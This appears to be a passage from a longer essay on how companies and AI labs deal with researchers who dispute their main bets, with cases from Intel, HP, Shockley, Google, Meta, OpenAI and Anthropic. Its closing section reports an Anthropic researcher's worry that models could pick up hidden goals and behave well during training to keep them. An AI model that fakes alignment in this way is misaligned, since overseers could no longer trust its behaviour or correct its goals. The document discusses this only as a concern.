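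The figures also cannot show which change caused the improvement. *Six decades of evidence* (2026), part of an argument over animal testing, points out that AstraZeneca changed its choice of targets, its patient selection, its safety tests and its laboratory models all at once. Companies also tend to reform after an unusually bad run, and the next few years are likely to be better whatever they do. Other companies may have been improving too. *The endless frontier* (2020) finds that, across the industry, failure rates in every phase except Phase III were lower for trials begun in 2010–2013 than for those of the previous decade. That is hard to reconcile with a falling industry average for success, so even the direction of the trend seems to depend on how one counts.

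The people reporting the success were AstraZeneca employees and shareholders. The first results came out in 2014, while AstraZeneca's board was resisting a takeover bid by Pfizer, arguing that the company's drugs were worth more.

Krol reports that by 2014 the success rate had fallen in Phase I and risen in Phase II. This counts in the reform's favour, because it is the pattern we would expect if teams had begun stopping weak drugs earlier. Luck or better chemistry would probably have raised both rates.

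### Chorus

In the early 2000s, Eli Lilly set up a small independent unit, Chorus, to find out cheaply whether a new drug was worth developing, and left its main development organisation unchanged. Eric Bonabeau, Neil Bodick and Robert Armstrong, two of whom had worked on Chorus, explained the reasoning in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2008. They argued that early development should look for the truth about a drug, and late development should try to make it succeed. In their view, when the same people do both jobs, they start trying to make the drug succeed too soon.

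A conventional team works out how to manufacture a drug in quantity and begins the long studies that regulators will eventually want before anyone knows whether the drug works. Lilly's Chorus unit put off as much of this as it could and designed the smallest trial likely to settle the main doubt about a drug. A few experienced drug developers planned the work, and outside contractors carried it out. Lilly's main organisation took over any drug that passed. When a drug failed, the Chorus staff moved on to another molecule, so the failure did not threaten anyone's department.

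Paul Owens and colleagues at Lilly reported in *A decade of innovation in pharmaceutical R&D* (2015) that Chorus had been substantially faster and cheaper than conventional development. They were describing their own company's unit, and the comparison is fair only if Chorus received drugs similar to those developed conventionally. Lilly could have ensured a fair comparison by assigning molecules to the two organisations at random, but a company is unlikely to let chance decide how a promising drug is developed.

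Small early tests can also reject good drugs, and that loss does not appear in the accounts. In the example of the ten drugs, suppose the $5 million test wrongly rejects the one good drug a fifth of the time. The company still saves about $198 million on average, but it loses one good drug in five. If a drug that works is worth more than about $990 million, the company would do better to skip the test and put all ten into Phase II. Some drugs are worth many times that, so the test is worth running only if it seldom rejects a good one.

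### Intel's memory chips

Intel's founders started the company in 1968 to make memory chips, and for years it led the market in the main kind, DRAM. It introduced its first microprocessor in 1971 as something of a sideline. Japanese manufacturers then took over the memory business. Robert Burgelman, a professor of management at Stanford, describes in *Fading Memories* (1994) how Intel's share of the DRAM market fell from more than 80 per cent in 1974 to little over 1 per cent in 1984.

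Through most of this time, senior managers still described Intel as a memory company. The technical argument for staying in memory was that the chips were simple and sold in huge numbers, so engineers believed they were the best product for perfecting a new manufacturing process. Salespeople added that customers wanted to buy everything from one supplier.

Intel's factories, however, followed a rule from the company's early years. When products competed for the same factory, production planners gave silicon wafers to the product with the highest margin per wafer. If a wafer could yield either 300 memory chips earning $1 each or 100 microprocessors earning $10 each, the planners would choose the microprocessors, which would earn $1,000 instead of $300. When Japanese competition pushed memory prices down, the gap grew and memory got even fewer wafers.

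By the end of 1984, only one Intel factory was still making DRAMs, though nobody in these meetings had needed to argue for leaving the memory business. Burgelman argues that middle managers following the rule had largely taken Intel out of memory before its leaders chose to leave. The leaders contributed mainly by keeping the rule in place. In late 1984 they also turned down the memory group's request to mass-produce the next generation of chips.

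In his book *Only the Paranoid Survive* (1996), Andrew Grove recounts a conversation about ending Intel's memory-chip business. In the middle of 1985, Grove, then Intel's president, asked the chief executive, Gordon Moore, what a new boss would do if the board threw them both out. Moore said the new boss would get Intel out of memory chips. Grove asked why the two of them shouldn't walk out the door, come back in and do it themselves.

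Even then, Grove found it hard to say that Intel was leaving the memory business. He writes that he let one manager persuade him to continue research on a memory product that both of them knew Intel had no plans to sell. When Intel finally told its customers about the decision, some wondered why it had taken so long.

Intel was well known for arguing. It taught new employees "constructive confrontation", which meant attacking a problem openly whatever the rank of the person on the other side. In *High Output Management* (1983), Grove called for free discussion, then a clear decision, then full support from everyone, including those who had argued against it. People later called this "disagree and commit". An engineer could still think the decision was wrong as long as he worked to make it succeed.

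This culture may have helped middle managers stand up for microprocessors, but it did not get senior managers to consider leaving memory until the factories had already shifted most of their production away from it. It was probably more useful after the decision, when Intel moved its memory engineers, who were among its best at developing new manufacturing processes, to microprocessors and needed them to work wholeheartedly on the business that had been chosen over theirs.

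If everyone who argued against a long scientific bet commits to it and stops arguing, nobody is left to point out that the evidence has changed. A lab that asks for this commitment should probably also set a date for reopening the question, so that doubters can stay quiet until then without giving up their objections.

Burgelman's account relies heavily on what Intel's managers told him after they knew how well microprocessors had done. The margin rule looks wise because microprocessors turned out to be a far better business, helped greatly by IBM's choice of an Intel chip for its personal computer. A company using the same rule could withhold resources from a new product whose margins are low now but would later have been high.

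### Stopping without a measure of success

AstraZeneca's managers could stop a project by pointing to questions they had set beforehand. At Lilly, people who were not responsible for the drug ran the test. Intel's planners moved resources by a rule, without anyone having to win the argument first. All three companies could eventually count something that everyone cared about, such as patients who got better or dollars per wafer. In basic research, people often disagree about what would count as success, and that disagreement may be what divides the doubters from the believers.

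Intel's margin rule seems the least suitable method for a research lab. Basic research has no profit margin, so the rule would end all of it. Even at Intel the rule governed factories, while memory research continued until shortly after the company formally left the memory business. The nearest equivalent in a lab would be to let researchers choose their projects and see which ones they abandon. PARC did something like this, and it would have counted against Alvy Ray Smith's colour graphics, which his colleagues walked past without stopping.

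An independent decider needs good judgement, not an agreed measure. But she has to understand the science, as Hounshell argued about DuPont, and the people who understand a specialised field best often work in it. There is also little experimental evidence that changing the decider helps. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records a mixed result for a 2022 study of whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation. A newcomer may like the project as much as her predecessor did, particularly in a lab that hires people who share its beliefs.

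Another common suggestion is to judge managers on how carefully they decide instead of on how things turn out. Itamar Simonson and Staw found in 1992 that this reduced escalation. Other researchers failed to replicate the result in 2021, and a second attempt with a stronger version of the treatment also failed, according to FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*.

Companies can still set criteria in advance when they have no measure of success. The two sides need to find results that one expects and the other does not, even if they disagree about what success would be. Suppose both accept that a sound method would pass a certain test 70 per cent of the time and an unsound one 20 per cent. A believer who is 80 per cent sure of the method should drop to 60 per cent if it fails, and to about 17 per cent after three failures on separate tests of this kind. A sceptic who started at 20 per cent should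 rise to 47 per cent after one pass and to 91 per cent after three.

The tests still have to be relevant to the real goal. AstraZeneca's teams had a numerical target, and they met it with seven nearly identical molecules. AI interpretability researchers run the same risk with proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a later goal. It would help if the sceptics chose some of the tests and somebody outside the project judged the results. That would combine AstraZeneca's approach with Lilly's, though nobody seems to have compared the combination with either approach alone.

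A lab can also make stopping less final by keeping the researchers. DuPont kept Carothers and his chemists on after their fibre work stopped in 1932, so Bolton could ask them when he wanted to try again.

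## What do researchers do after they are overruled?

Many overruled researchers accept the decision, though company histories seldom mention them. Wallace Carothers stayed at DuPont when the fibre work stopped, and Frederick Brooks agreed to lead the computer family he had argued against. Others carry on with the rejected idea. Some do so by bootlegging, which is research done without management's approval, on company time or with company equipment. Others leave and found a spin-off, a new firm in the same industry.

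### Chuck House's display

In 1966 Chuck House, a young engineer at the electronics company Hewlett-Packard, started work on a monitor for airport control towers. The US aviation regulator wanted a large screen that showed each aircraft as a dot with its flight number beside it. The prototype blurred the letters, which made it unsuitable for control towers. But it could draw moving pictures very fast, and House thought that doctors, scientists and computer users would want one.

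HP did not let engineers show prototypes to customers, in case competitors heard about them. House (2011) recalls in *The Inside Story of the HP 1300A X-Y Display* that he got round this rule by arguing that HP had no secret to protect if it was about to cancel the product. Dar Howard, his boss's boss, let him take the prototype on a Christmas trip to California. House removed the front seat of his Volkswagen to fit the prototype in and visited about twenty possible customers in two weeks.

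When HP's co-founder David Packard reviewed the division that February, its managers told him they had found only a few buyers. The marketing manager expected to sell 31 units. Packard said he didn't want to "see this project in the lab" the next year. House protested, and Howard let him continue for another nine months, which House says cost about $60,000. The workshops gave the project no priority, so House gave the model shop a case of beer for weekend work and the toolmakers a keg for working extra evenings. Packard came back a year later and shouted that he had told them to kill the project. House answered that Packard had only asked not to see it in the lab, and that it was now in production.

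HP eventually sold about 17,000 large-screen displays for $35 million. Alan Kay, who later worked at Xerox PARC, used one of the first for an early personal computer.

The story became famous because HP gave House a "Medal of Defiance", but House remembers the medal as a joke present when he changed jobs in 1982. He threw the certificate away and learned only twenty years later that Packard had approved it. Long before the medal, Howard had taken the display programme away from House because of a tactless speech House gave about how companies treat new ideas. House says the affair set his career back five years.

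House's manager, Howard, knew about the work, paid for it and protected him from Packard, so House was less of a lone rebel than the legend suggests.

### Does bootlegging pay?

People still tell House's story because the display sold. In *Going Underground*, Criscuolo, Salter and Ter Wal (2014) took a broader sample, from a large technology company they call Neptune. Neptune gave researchers no free time for their own ideas, and managers checked how they spent their hours. Researchers described unofficial projects in interviews but were reluctant to report them in a company-supported survey, because they feared senior managers would find out and punish them. The 2010 survey was therefore anonymous. It went to all 600 senior scientists and engineers on the company's technical career ladder, of whom 408 replied and 238 gave complete enough answers to analyse.

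Survey respondents rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I am running several pet projects". They also reported what share of a typical week they spent on unofficial projects, both then and three years earlier. Criscuolo and colleagues measured performance by Neptune's annual rating, in which line managers judged each person's contribution to new products and processes. About a quarter of the sample had the top rating, which affected pay and promotion.

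In 2007 these researchers spent an average of 14 per cent of their time on unofficial projects, or about two-thirds of a day a week. Criscuolo and colleagues estimate that raising this to 23 per cent, a little over a day a week, increased the chance of a top rating in 2010 by 17 per cent. They calculated this for someone at headquarters who already had a top rating two years earlier, so it may not hold for a researcher without a reputation. *Bootlegging and Individual Innovation Performance* (Huang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) likewise finds that creative people with high status benefit from bootlegging.

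The benefit also depended on the unit. Bootlegging made no difference in units that won few top ratings, or where colleagues did little of it. Partway through the study, Neptune brought in stricter checks on early ideas, and researchers who responded by bootlegging more were less likely to get a top rating. They may have found fewer colleagues willing to help, or moved towards ideas the company couldn't use. Neptune had no comparison group exempt from the new checks, so the study cannot show that the extra bootlegging made top ratings less likely.

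Criscuolo and colleagues found that bootlegging in 2007 predicted later ratings, while earlier ratings did not predict later bootlegging. This is evidence against the possibility that good researchers get away with more bootlegging. But researchers reported their 2007 bootlegging from memory in 2010, and a researcher is likely to remember a side project better if it succeeded. The ratings also leave out the hours that Neptune lost on side projects that failed.

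Most bootleggers at Neptune were trying out ideas before showing them to anyone, but some had already been turned down. Managers told one group of engineers that consumers would hate their product. The engineers made some by hand and gave it to ten people nearby, and nine liked it. One senior engineer said that having data against a more powerful manager "changes the whole power balance". Many employees believe they need solid data before they speak up, and bootlegging is one way to get it.

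Bootleg research is probably a weak check on a core bet, however. Augsdörfer found in *Path dependency in unplanned R&D* that it mostly builds in small steps on what the firm already knows. That should reassure managers who fear chaos, but it also suggests that most bootleggers extend their company's approach rather than test a rival one.

### Why labs tolerate what they forbid

Companies could stop most bootlegging if they tried. *Stealing Fire* (Mainemelis, 2010) explains why many don't, looking only at cases where a manager has told someone to stop. It draws on the sociologist Robert Merton's idea that people break rules when a society teaches them to want something but gives them no permitted way to get it. A lab encourages everyone to have new ideas but can pay to develop only a few, so the better it is at encouraging them, the more often it has to tell keen people to drop theirs.

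Punishing every researcher who carried on after being overruled might stop people from proposing ideas, but punishing nobody would make managers' orders meaningless. Mainemelis expects companies that value new ideas to be deliberately inconsistent, punishing some offenders and ignoring or rewarding others. Companies can also reward the idea without acknowledging the disobedience. The citation for House's medal referred to his "total defiance of adverse market studies" but did not mention that he had defied Packard.

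This suits the company, which learns something about a rejected idea without giving it a budget and can adopt or stop it once there is more evidence. No manager has promised that the idea will work, so there is less danger of escalation. The researcher carries the risk and cannot know beforehand whether he will get a medal or lose his job. That favours people with protectors, or with unusual faith in their own ideas. Mainemelis admits that such faith is an unreliable guide to an idea's value, but thinks skill at presenting the idea to a committee is no better.

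Mainemelis also predicts that disobedient projects will fail more often than approved ones but produce more radical results when they succeed, because managers tend to reject the riskiest ideas. Disobedient projects would then be more useful against a mistaken core bet than the cautious bootlegging Augsdörfer describes. But this is a theory, which Mainemelis illustrates with successes such as House's display and a 3M machine for slitting tape, and nobody has a list of the failures. De Jong, Mulhuijzen and Schemmann (2025), in *The nature of underground innovation*, add that some secret projects do not fit the theory, which describes people short of approved resources.

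### Bootlegging needs cheap equipment

A researcher can think about a forbidden idea without any resources, but eventually she needs materials and machines. She can continue in secret only if she gets them without senior managers noticing. House already had a working prototype, and the money he needed was small enough for Howard to approve alone. The Neptune engineers made their product by hand. Mainemelis describes a scientist at the Japanese company Nichia who wanted expensive equipment for research on bright LEDs. When his boss told him to stop, he learned to build the equipment himself.

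An overruled AI researcher can't build her own data centre, so she has to use the company's chips. Suppose the company has 10,000 for research. If she runs eight of them overnight, she is using less than 0.1% of the total, and probably nobody will ask why. If her idea needs 2,000 chips for a month, she is using a fifth of the total. Other teams will notice their work slowing down, and whoever schedules the machines will want to know what the job is for. At $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost about $2.9 million, far more than a friendly manager could overlook.

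An overruled researcher can still try the idea on a small model. That may be enough if the dispute is about whether the method works at all. But if management objects that the method will not work at full scale, a small experiment cannot settle the dispute, and the researcher could not hide a full-scale one.

Criscuolo and colleagues suggest that a company might do better to tolerate some bootlegging than to give everyone official free time, partly because forbidden work is more attractive. That advice makes sense only where researchers can use the equipment without approval. A lab whose experiments depend on scarce computing would have to openly set some of it aside for work that the research director has not approved and perhaps expects to fail.

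### When people leave

Many people leave their company to start their own, although Gifford Pinchot told readers in the subtitle of *Intrapreneuring* (1985), the book that made House famous, that they didn't have to leave to become entrepreneurs. In *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs*, Klepper and Thompson (2009) report that spin-offs make up at least a fifth of new entrants in many innovative industries, and they explain these firms with a model of managers who cannot agree.

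In the model, there is a best strategy that nobody knows, and a firm loses value in proportion to the square of its distance from it. Managers collect evidence and tell each other what they have found. If they all knew how good each other's evidence was, they would end up with the same estimate. But one manager has better evidence than her colleagues realise. She leaves when

(her estimate − the firm's choice)² ≥ the cost of starting a firm

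Suppose five managers are deciding how much to spend on a new method. The value the lab loses grows with the square of its spending error, and a $3 million error costs it $9 million. One manager's experiments suggest spending $10 million, and the other four managers' experiments suggest spending nothing. Her experiments have a quarter of the variance of anyone else's, so she gives them four times the weight and estimates that the lab should spend $5 million. Her colleagues weight all the evidence equally and settle on $2 million. If the lab averages the five opinions, it will spend $2.6 million. She thinks that is $2.4 million too little, which would cost the lab about $5.8 million.

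Suppose it would cost a researcher $8 million to start her own firm. She stays at the lab as long as she expects to lose less than that by staying. Then a new owner buys the lab and stops listening to her, and spending falls to $2 million, which is $3 million less than she wants. She now expects to lose $9 million by staying, so she leaves.

Klepper and Thompson compare the model with five patterns from studies of industries such as cars, semiconductors, lasers, tyres and disk drives:

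- Firms produce most spin-offs in middle age. In several industries the rate rises until a firm is about 14 and then falls. In the model, young firms have little evidence to disagree about, and old ones have so much that opinions converge.
- Spin-offs are more common around a takeover or a change of chief executive, when managers lose influence.
- Better firms produce more spin-offs, because unusually well-informed people improve a firm before they leave it.
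- Better firms also produce better spin-offs, for the same reason.
- Spin-offs do better than other new firms.

The match is weaker evidence for the model than it looks, because Klepper and Thompson knew these patterns when they designed it, and they concede that the success of spin-offs is "virtually built into" it. Disk drives and tyres do not show the middle-age pattern. People may also found good firms because they learned the business from a good employer. Above all, Klepper and Thompson assume that the person who leaves knows more than her colleagues. A manager who overrated her own experiments would leave at the same point, so the decision to leave is weak evidence about who was right.

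The histories of 30 prominent spin-offs are more direct evidence that disagreement matters. The laser maker Spectra-Physics studied miniaturising one of its lasers but decided against it. A research manager who had worked on the project left to help found Uniphase, whose small lasers led to hand-held scanners. But many of the quarrels were not about science. Of the 13 semiconductor spin-offs, Klepper and Thompson trace five to disagreements over strategy, such as whether integrated circuits had a future. Seven followed conflicts with management, often after an outsider took over, and one came from personal tensions. Klepper and Thompson also chose mostly leading spin-offs, which leaves out people who quit over an idea that then failed.

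A lab that changes its core bet may lose the people who believed in the old one. Thompson and Chen (2011) point out in *Disagreements, employee spinoffs and the choice of technology* that many spin-offs formed to continue an old technology that the parent firm was giving up. When Xerox dropped helium-cadmium lasers, some of its technical staff left to keep making them.

### Eight engineers leave Shockley

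William Shockley left Bell Labs in 1955 to start a semiconductor laboratory in California, with money from the businessman Arnold Beckman. They meant to make transistors by diffusing impurities into silicon. Shockley hired an exceptional group of young scientists, including Robert Noyce, Gordon Moore and Jean Hoerni, and then lost interest in the transistor. Riordan (2007), in *From Bell Labs to Silicon Valley*, says we can only guess why.

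Shockley now wanted to make a four-layer diode, a simple switch he had patented. To make one, workers had to polish both sides of a silicon wafer until they were exactly parallel and then diffuse impurities into both at once. If the sides were slightly off, each diode switched on at a different voltage. Noyce and Moore argued that the company should start with the three-layer transistor, get a product on sale, and try the diode later. Shockley set up a separate group to work on the diode, mostly in secret.

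Shockley was also a bad manager. He investigated some of his employees' backgrounds and humiliated one of them where the others could hear. In May 1957, when Beckman asked him to control spending, he walked out of the meeting shouting that he could take his group elsewhere, but nobody followed him. Eight of his best people resigned on 18 September, including Noyce, Moore and Hoerni.

Within days, the researchers who left Shockley had a $1.38 million agreement with Fairchild Camera and Instrument, and they set up Fairchild Semiconductor just over a mile away. They had prototype transistors by May 1958, sold more than $500,000 worth that year, and ended the year in profit. The staff who had stayed with Shockley were still struggling to make diodes. His company slowly failed, while Fairchild helped invent the integrated circuit.

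This is unusually good evidence about a rejected idea, because two groups with the same training pursued rival plans at the same time. The comparison is still biased against the diode, because the eight who left were among the people most likely to make it work. Fairchild also benefited from Shockley, who had hired the team and shown them an unpublished Bell Labs paper on a vital technique. Nobody knows whether the eight would have stayed if a kinder manager had insisted on the diode.

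Fairchild's founders were no better at hearing dissent once they ran their own company. Moore became head of research, and in 1961 two groups left because, according to Klepper and Thompson, he had not seen the full potential of integrated circuits. Fairchild eventually produced 24 spin-offs, including Moore and Noyce's Intel.

### The people who stay

Suppose seven members of a ten-person team think their method has an 80 per cent chance of being sound, and the other three think it has a 30 per cent chance. The average estimate is 65 per cent. If the three sceptics leave, the average rises to 80 per cent, although nobody has run an experiment. A director who collects anonymous forecasts before and after they leave will find her team more confident, and she may take that as good news.

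The team also becomes slower to change its mind. Suppose it has agreed to stop if its average confidence that the method is sound falls below 50 per cent, and the method fails a test like the one in the earlier example, which a sound method passes 70 per cent of the time and an unsound one 20 per cent. Each believer's confidence drops to 60 per cent and each sceptic's to 14 per cent, so the full team would average 46 per cent and stop. Without the sceptics, the average is 60 per cent and the work continues. The remaining seven stop only after a second failure, which brings them down to 36 per cent. If each test takes a year, the sceptics' departure delays the decision to stop by a year.

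Losing the sceptics also changes reviews. If the director picks three of the ten at random to review the project, there is a 71 per cent chance that at least one will be a sceptic. Once the three sceptics have left, that chance falls to zero. She could hire new ones, but Van den Steen's work on shared beliefs suggests that she will prefer people who agree with her.

If the researchers who stay are right about the method, the lab may be better off after the dissenters leave. Seven people who trust the method will probably work harder on it than ten who keep arguing about whether to pursue it. The departure may also prompt managers to examine their mistakes. McKendrick, Wade and Jaffee argue in *A Good Riddance?* (2009), a study of disk drive makers, that people exaggerate the harm spin-offs do to their parent firms, and that losing staff this way can help an old firm catch up with a changed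 market. The harm is also hard to measure, because a decline that seems to follow a departure may have started before it. In Klepper and Thompson's model, most firms that produce spin-offs are still ahead of their rivals at the time but have already begun to lose ground, because they have been following a strategy that their best-informed manager thinks is wrong.

If three of a lab's ten researchers reject its method and leave, the balance of opinion across the industry stays the same, but the three can now test their own idea. That is a gain if they can afford the test. The eight researchers who left Shockley Semiconductor could do it with $1.38 million. Researchers who have left OpenAI, Meta, Google or Anthropic to pursue a different approach may need far more. If they can't raise it, the old lab loses its critics and nobody tests their idea.

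Companies can make leaving harder with contracts that bar people from joining or founding a competitor. In the model, these contracts raise the cost of starting a firm, so the critic stays through larger disagreements. But they don't make anyone listen to her, and they weaken her threat to leave. Klepper and Thompson suggest governments might do well to restrict such contracts, because spin-offs make up for the limits of established firms' judgement.

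A lab that cannot keep its sceptics can ask them, before they leave, to write down which results they expect and by when. The researchers who stay will then know what to look for when the sceptics' new firm runs the experiment that the old lab refused to fund.

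## How do AI companies handle disagreement about their main bets?

AI companies have treated internal critics very differently. Google fired an engineer who disputed one of its best-known papers. Meta employed a famous scientist for years while he said publicly that its main approach to AI was wrong. At Anthropic, the head of alignment science has said publicly that the company has no plan yet for the hardest part of its safety problem. One reason is that the critics were arguing about different things. Some disputed whether a method worked, some wanted computing power or permission to publish, and others doubted that their company should be building more powerful AI at all.

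### Google's chip-design paper

Before a company can make a chip, engineers must decide where on the silicon to put its large blocks, such as memories. A good layout keeps the wires short and avoids crowding, and finding one can take people weeks. In April 2020 a Google team led by Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini announced a program that had learned to do this by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The program placed the blocks one at a time, and each attempt got a score based on wire length, density and congestion. In June 2021 the team reported in *Nature* that the program could match or beat human designers on every key measure in under six hours. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's research division, was a co-author.

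Satrajit Chatterjee managed engineers in the same division, and part of his job was to find out whether Google could sell the method. He later sued Google, and *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (Chatterjee, 2023) gives his account of what happened. His team compared the program with simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout and mostly keeps the ones that improve it. In October 2020 he told Dean, Goldie and others that annealing seemed to outperform the program reliably.

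After a long argument by email, somebody suggested a study to reconcile the two teams' results, and Chatterjee's team finished it in March 2021. The two methods did about equally well on most blocks, but annealing was faster and did better on crowded ones. A member of the original team repeated the experiments and got consistent results. The study was a sensible way to settle a technical argument, but Google had already sent the paper to *Nature* in November 2020, and according to Chatterjee it was published without his team's data.

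Both sides also cite what appears to be the same test. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, report that in a blind comparison in May 2020 their method beat one leading commercial program on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. It beat another by 15 to 1. Chatterjee says the 13 wins came from eight different variants of the method, while the commercial programs ran on their default settings. He adds that a third of one program's runs failed and that the team counted the failures as losses.

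If he is right about the variants, 13 wins out of 20 are not impressive. Suppose eight variants and two commercial programs are equally good, all ten run on every block, and luck decides which does best. One of the eight variants would then come first on 16 of the 20 blocks on average. Variants of one method probably do well on the same blocks, so the true figure would be lower, but choosing the best variant after seeing the results is still a large advantage. Goldie and colleagues deny any cherry-picking.

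By late 2020 Chatterjee had gone beyond saying that the method was oversold and told managers that Google risked defrauding a chip-software company with which it was discussing a $120 million cloud-computing deal. Eli Collins, a vice president, defended him in the email argument as "a skeptical researcher rationally worried" about overselling to a partner. Five months later Collins gave Chatterjee a written warning accusing him of making "uncredible claims" of fraud in an unprofessional manner. The warning lowered his performance rating and made him ineligible for promotion that year.

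Chatterjee and several colleagues then described their results in a paper, *Stronger Baselines*. A committee Google set up to review it refused permission to publish in early 2022. Goldie and colleagues say the committee found that the experiments didn't support the paper's conclusions. Chatterjee had objected that the committee's chairman reported up to Dean, an author of the paper that *Stronger Baselines* criticized. Chatterjee said he would take the matter to Google's chief executive and the board of its parent company, and Google fired him in March.

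Google said it had dismissed Satrajit Chatterjee "with cause" but would not elaborate (Silicon UK, *Google Fires Senior Researcher In Latest AI Row*). Goldie told the *New York Times* that he had harassed her and Mirhoseini for years by spreading misinformation about them (Inquirer, *Google faces internal battle over AI research on speeding chip design*, 2022). His lawyer denied this. Goldie and colleagues also say he admitted to a Google investigator that he had no evidence of fraud, which he denies. In July 2023 a California judge tentatively allowed his claims of wrongful dismissal and whistleblower retaliation to go ahead (Bloomberg, *Fired Google AI Engineer's Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead*, 2023), without deciding whose account was true.

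The technical argument continued outside Google, where Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) tested the program independently in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. Goldie and colleagues replied that an earlier version of this test had crippled their method by not letting the program practise on other chips first, which they consider its main advantage. They also objected that the test had used 26 processes to collect experience instead of 512, stopped training too soon, and used outdated chips. Cheng and colleagues then ran the tests again with Google's own pre-trained model, 256 processes, twice the suggested amount of training and more modern designs. Annealing and human experts still did better than the program, using far less computing.

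*Nature* investigated the paper and upheld it in 2024, adding a clarification. Google has also used the program for more blocks in each of three successive generations of its own AI chips, from 10 to 15 to 25. This is good evidence that the program helps Google's engineers, who would be unlikely to accept bad layouts to protect a paper's reputation. It does not show that annealing, an older method, would have done worse with the same effort.

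Nobody in this exchange is neutral. Goldie and colleagues are defending their own paper, Andrew Kahng helped to create a competing program, and a researcher who co-wrote *Stronger Baselines* later joined a company that sells competing software. At Google, people who reported to one side decided the scientific question, much as Jack Morton and John Pierce had decided theirs at Bell Labs. Google could have published both papers and let readers judge. The personnel department handled the accusation of fraud and, according to Chatterjee, never asked him what it was based on.

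### Yann LeCun and Meta

Yann LeCun founded Meta's AI research laboratory in 2013, when the company was called Facebook. While Meta was spending heavily on large language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text, he told audiences that such models would never reach human-level intelligence. He thought text contained too little information about the physical world. He preferred "world models", which learn from video and other data to predict what will happen next. His designs predict a simplified description of the next scene instead of every detail.

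He also argued that a language model's mistakes add up. If each word has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model cannot recover, an answer of *n* words stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is one in a thousand, a thousand-word answer has a 37 per cent chance of staying on course.

Morton's calculation about chips had the same form, and both depend on a doubtful assumption. LeCun assumed that a model cannot notice and correct its mistakes, but newer models often do. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Such a proof would be almost impossible if errors accumulated as LeCun described. It is weaker evidence against his argument about the physical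 world, because a proof requires no knowledge of how objects move.

Meta let LeCun say all this and paid for his research, but put far more money into language models. In the summer of 2025, after its latest models had disappointed, it set up a group to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Alexandr Wang, the young founder of a data-labelling company, ran the group, and LeCun was made to report to him. In November LeCun announced that he was leaving to start a company to build world models. The timing fits Klepper and Thompson's finding that spin-offs are more common when new managers take over. By March 2026 his company had raised about $1 billion.

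LeCun had plenty of freedom to object but little control over the budget. He was in a stronger position than Chatterjee because he was one of the most famous people in the field and was criticising an approach that the whole industry used. Chatterjee was saying that particular colleagues, including the head of his division, had published a false result. Managers usually find it easier to tolerate criticism of a general approach than a claim that their colleagues' result is false, even though the claim about the result is easier to check.

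Two departures in January 2026 were similar but less clear. Jerry Tworek, who had helped lead work on reasoning models at OpenAI, left to explore research he said was hard to do there. David Silver, who led the team behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left Google DeepMind to found a company. He had argued the year before that AI should learn mainly from its own experience instead of from human writing. Both wanted to pursue ideas their employers were not putting first. But neither has described losing a particular argument, and a researcher with an outstanding record can have many other reasons to start a company.

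### Computing power and permission to publish

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, one of the company's co-founders. Its task was to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much cleverer than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then.

The wording mattered because a company could keep such a promise in full while the team became a tiny part of its research. If the company had 10,000 chips when it promised the team 20 per cent of them, and 100,000 chips two years later, the team's 2,000 chips would be only 2 per cent of the new total.

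The team seems to have received less computing power than even the modest reading implied. People familiar with the team told *Fortune* that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down requests for much less than 20 per cent. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to new products. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and promised to do it. OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other groups, and Leike went to Anthropic.

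Like DuPont's general managers, OpenAI could stop the work without rejecting the ideas behind it. Because OpenAI did not publish how it divided its chips, outsiders couldn't tell whether it was keeping its promise until the people affected had left.

Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru, who helped lead its research on AI ethics, began in 2020 with a paper about large language models, which Google was about to make central to its business. She and her co-authors, including the linguist Emily Bender, warned that training ever larger models used a lot of energy, that the models absorbed prejudices from their training text, and that people could mistake their fluent answers for understanding.

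In November 2020 managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove her name and those of the other Google authors. She asked who had objected and why, and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google did not meet her conditions. She also criticised the company in an email to colleagues. Google said it accepted her resignation immediately, but she says it fired her.

Dean told staff that the paper had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that the authors had submitted it for internal review only a day before their deadline. Researchers replied that Google often approved papers at such short notice. More than 2,000 employees signed a protest. Google's chief executive apologised that the episode had made some employees doubt their place at the company, and Google changed some of its procedures.

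Dean's complaint about missing references may have been fair, but reviewers who ask for such changes normally let authors make them. According to Chatterjee, the chip paper that Dean co-wrote went to *Nature* without Google's usual internal review, while the paper criticising it had to satisfy a special committee. If so, Google was strictest with the papers it had most reason to dislike. Outsiders who judge a company's methods by what its researchers publish would then get too favourable a picture.

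### Should Anthropic be building more powerful AI?

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was not taking safety seriously enough. Anthropic is betting that the world will be safer if a careful company is among the leaders in AI. In 2025 and 2026, some of its staff openly disagreed about how well the bet was going.

In late 2025, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a version of a document he had written for colleagues. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Hubinger thought that existing models were fairly well aligned, but that this was the easy part, because people could still read what a model had done and see whether it was bad. He thought they would not be able to do that reliably once models were smarter than people.

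He was most worried about training models on long projects in the real world, such as running a business. Such training might reward a model for gaining money and influence, and a model that had picked up goals of its own might behave well during training to keep them. In early 2024 he put the chance that this would be catastrophic at 20–25 per cent, and nearly two years later he thought the company had hardly begun to face the problem. He had become less worried that a model would develop dangerous goals just from learning to predict text, lowering his estimate of the chance from 5–10 per cent to 1–5 per cent because much larger models had shown no sign of it.

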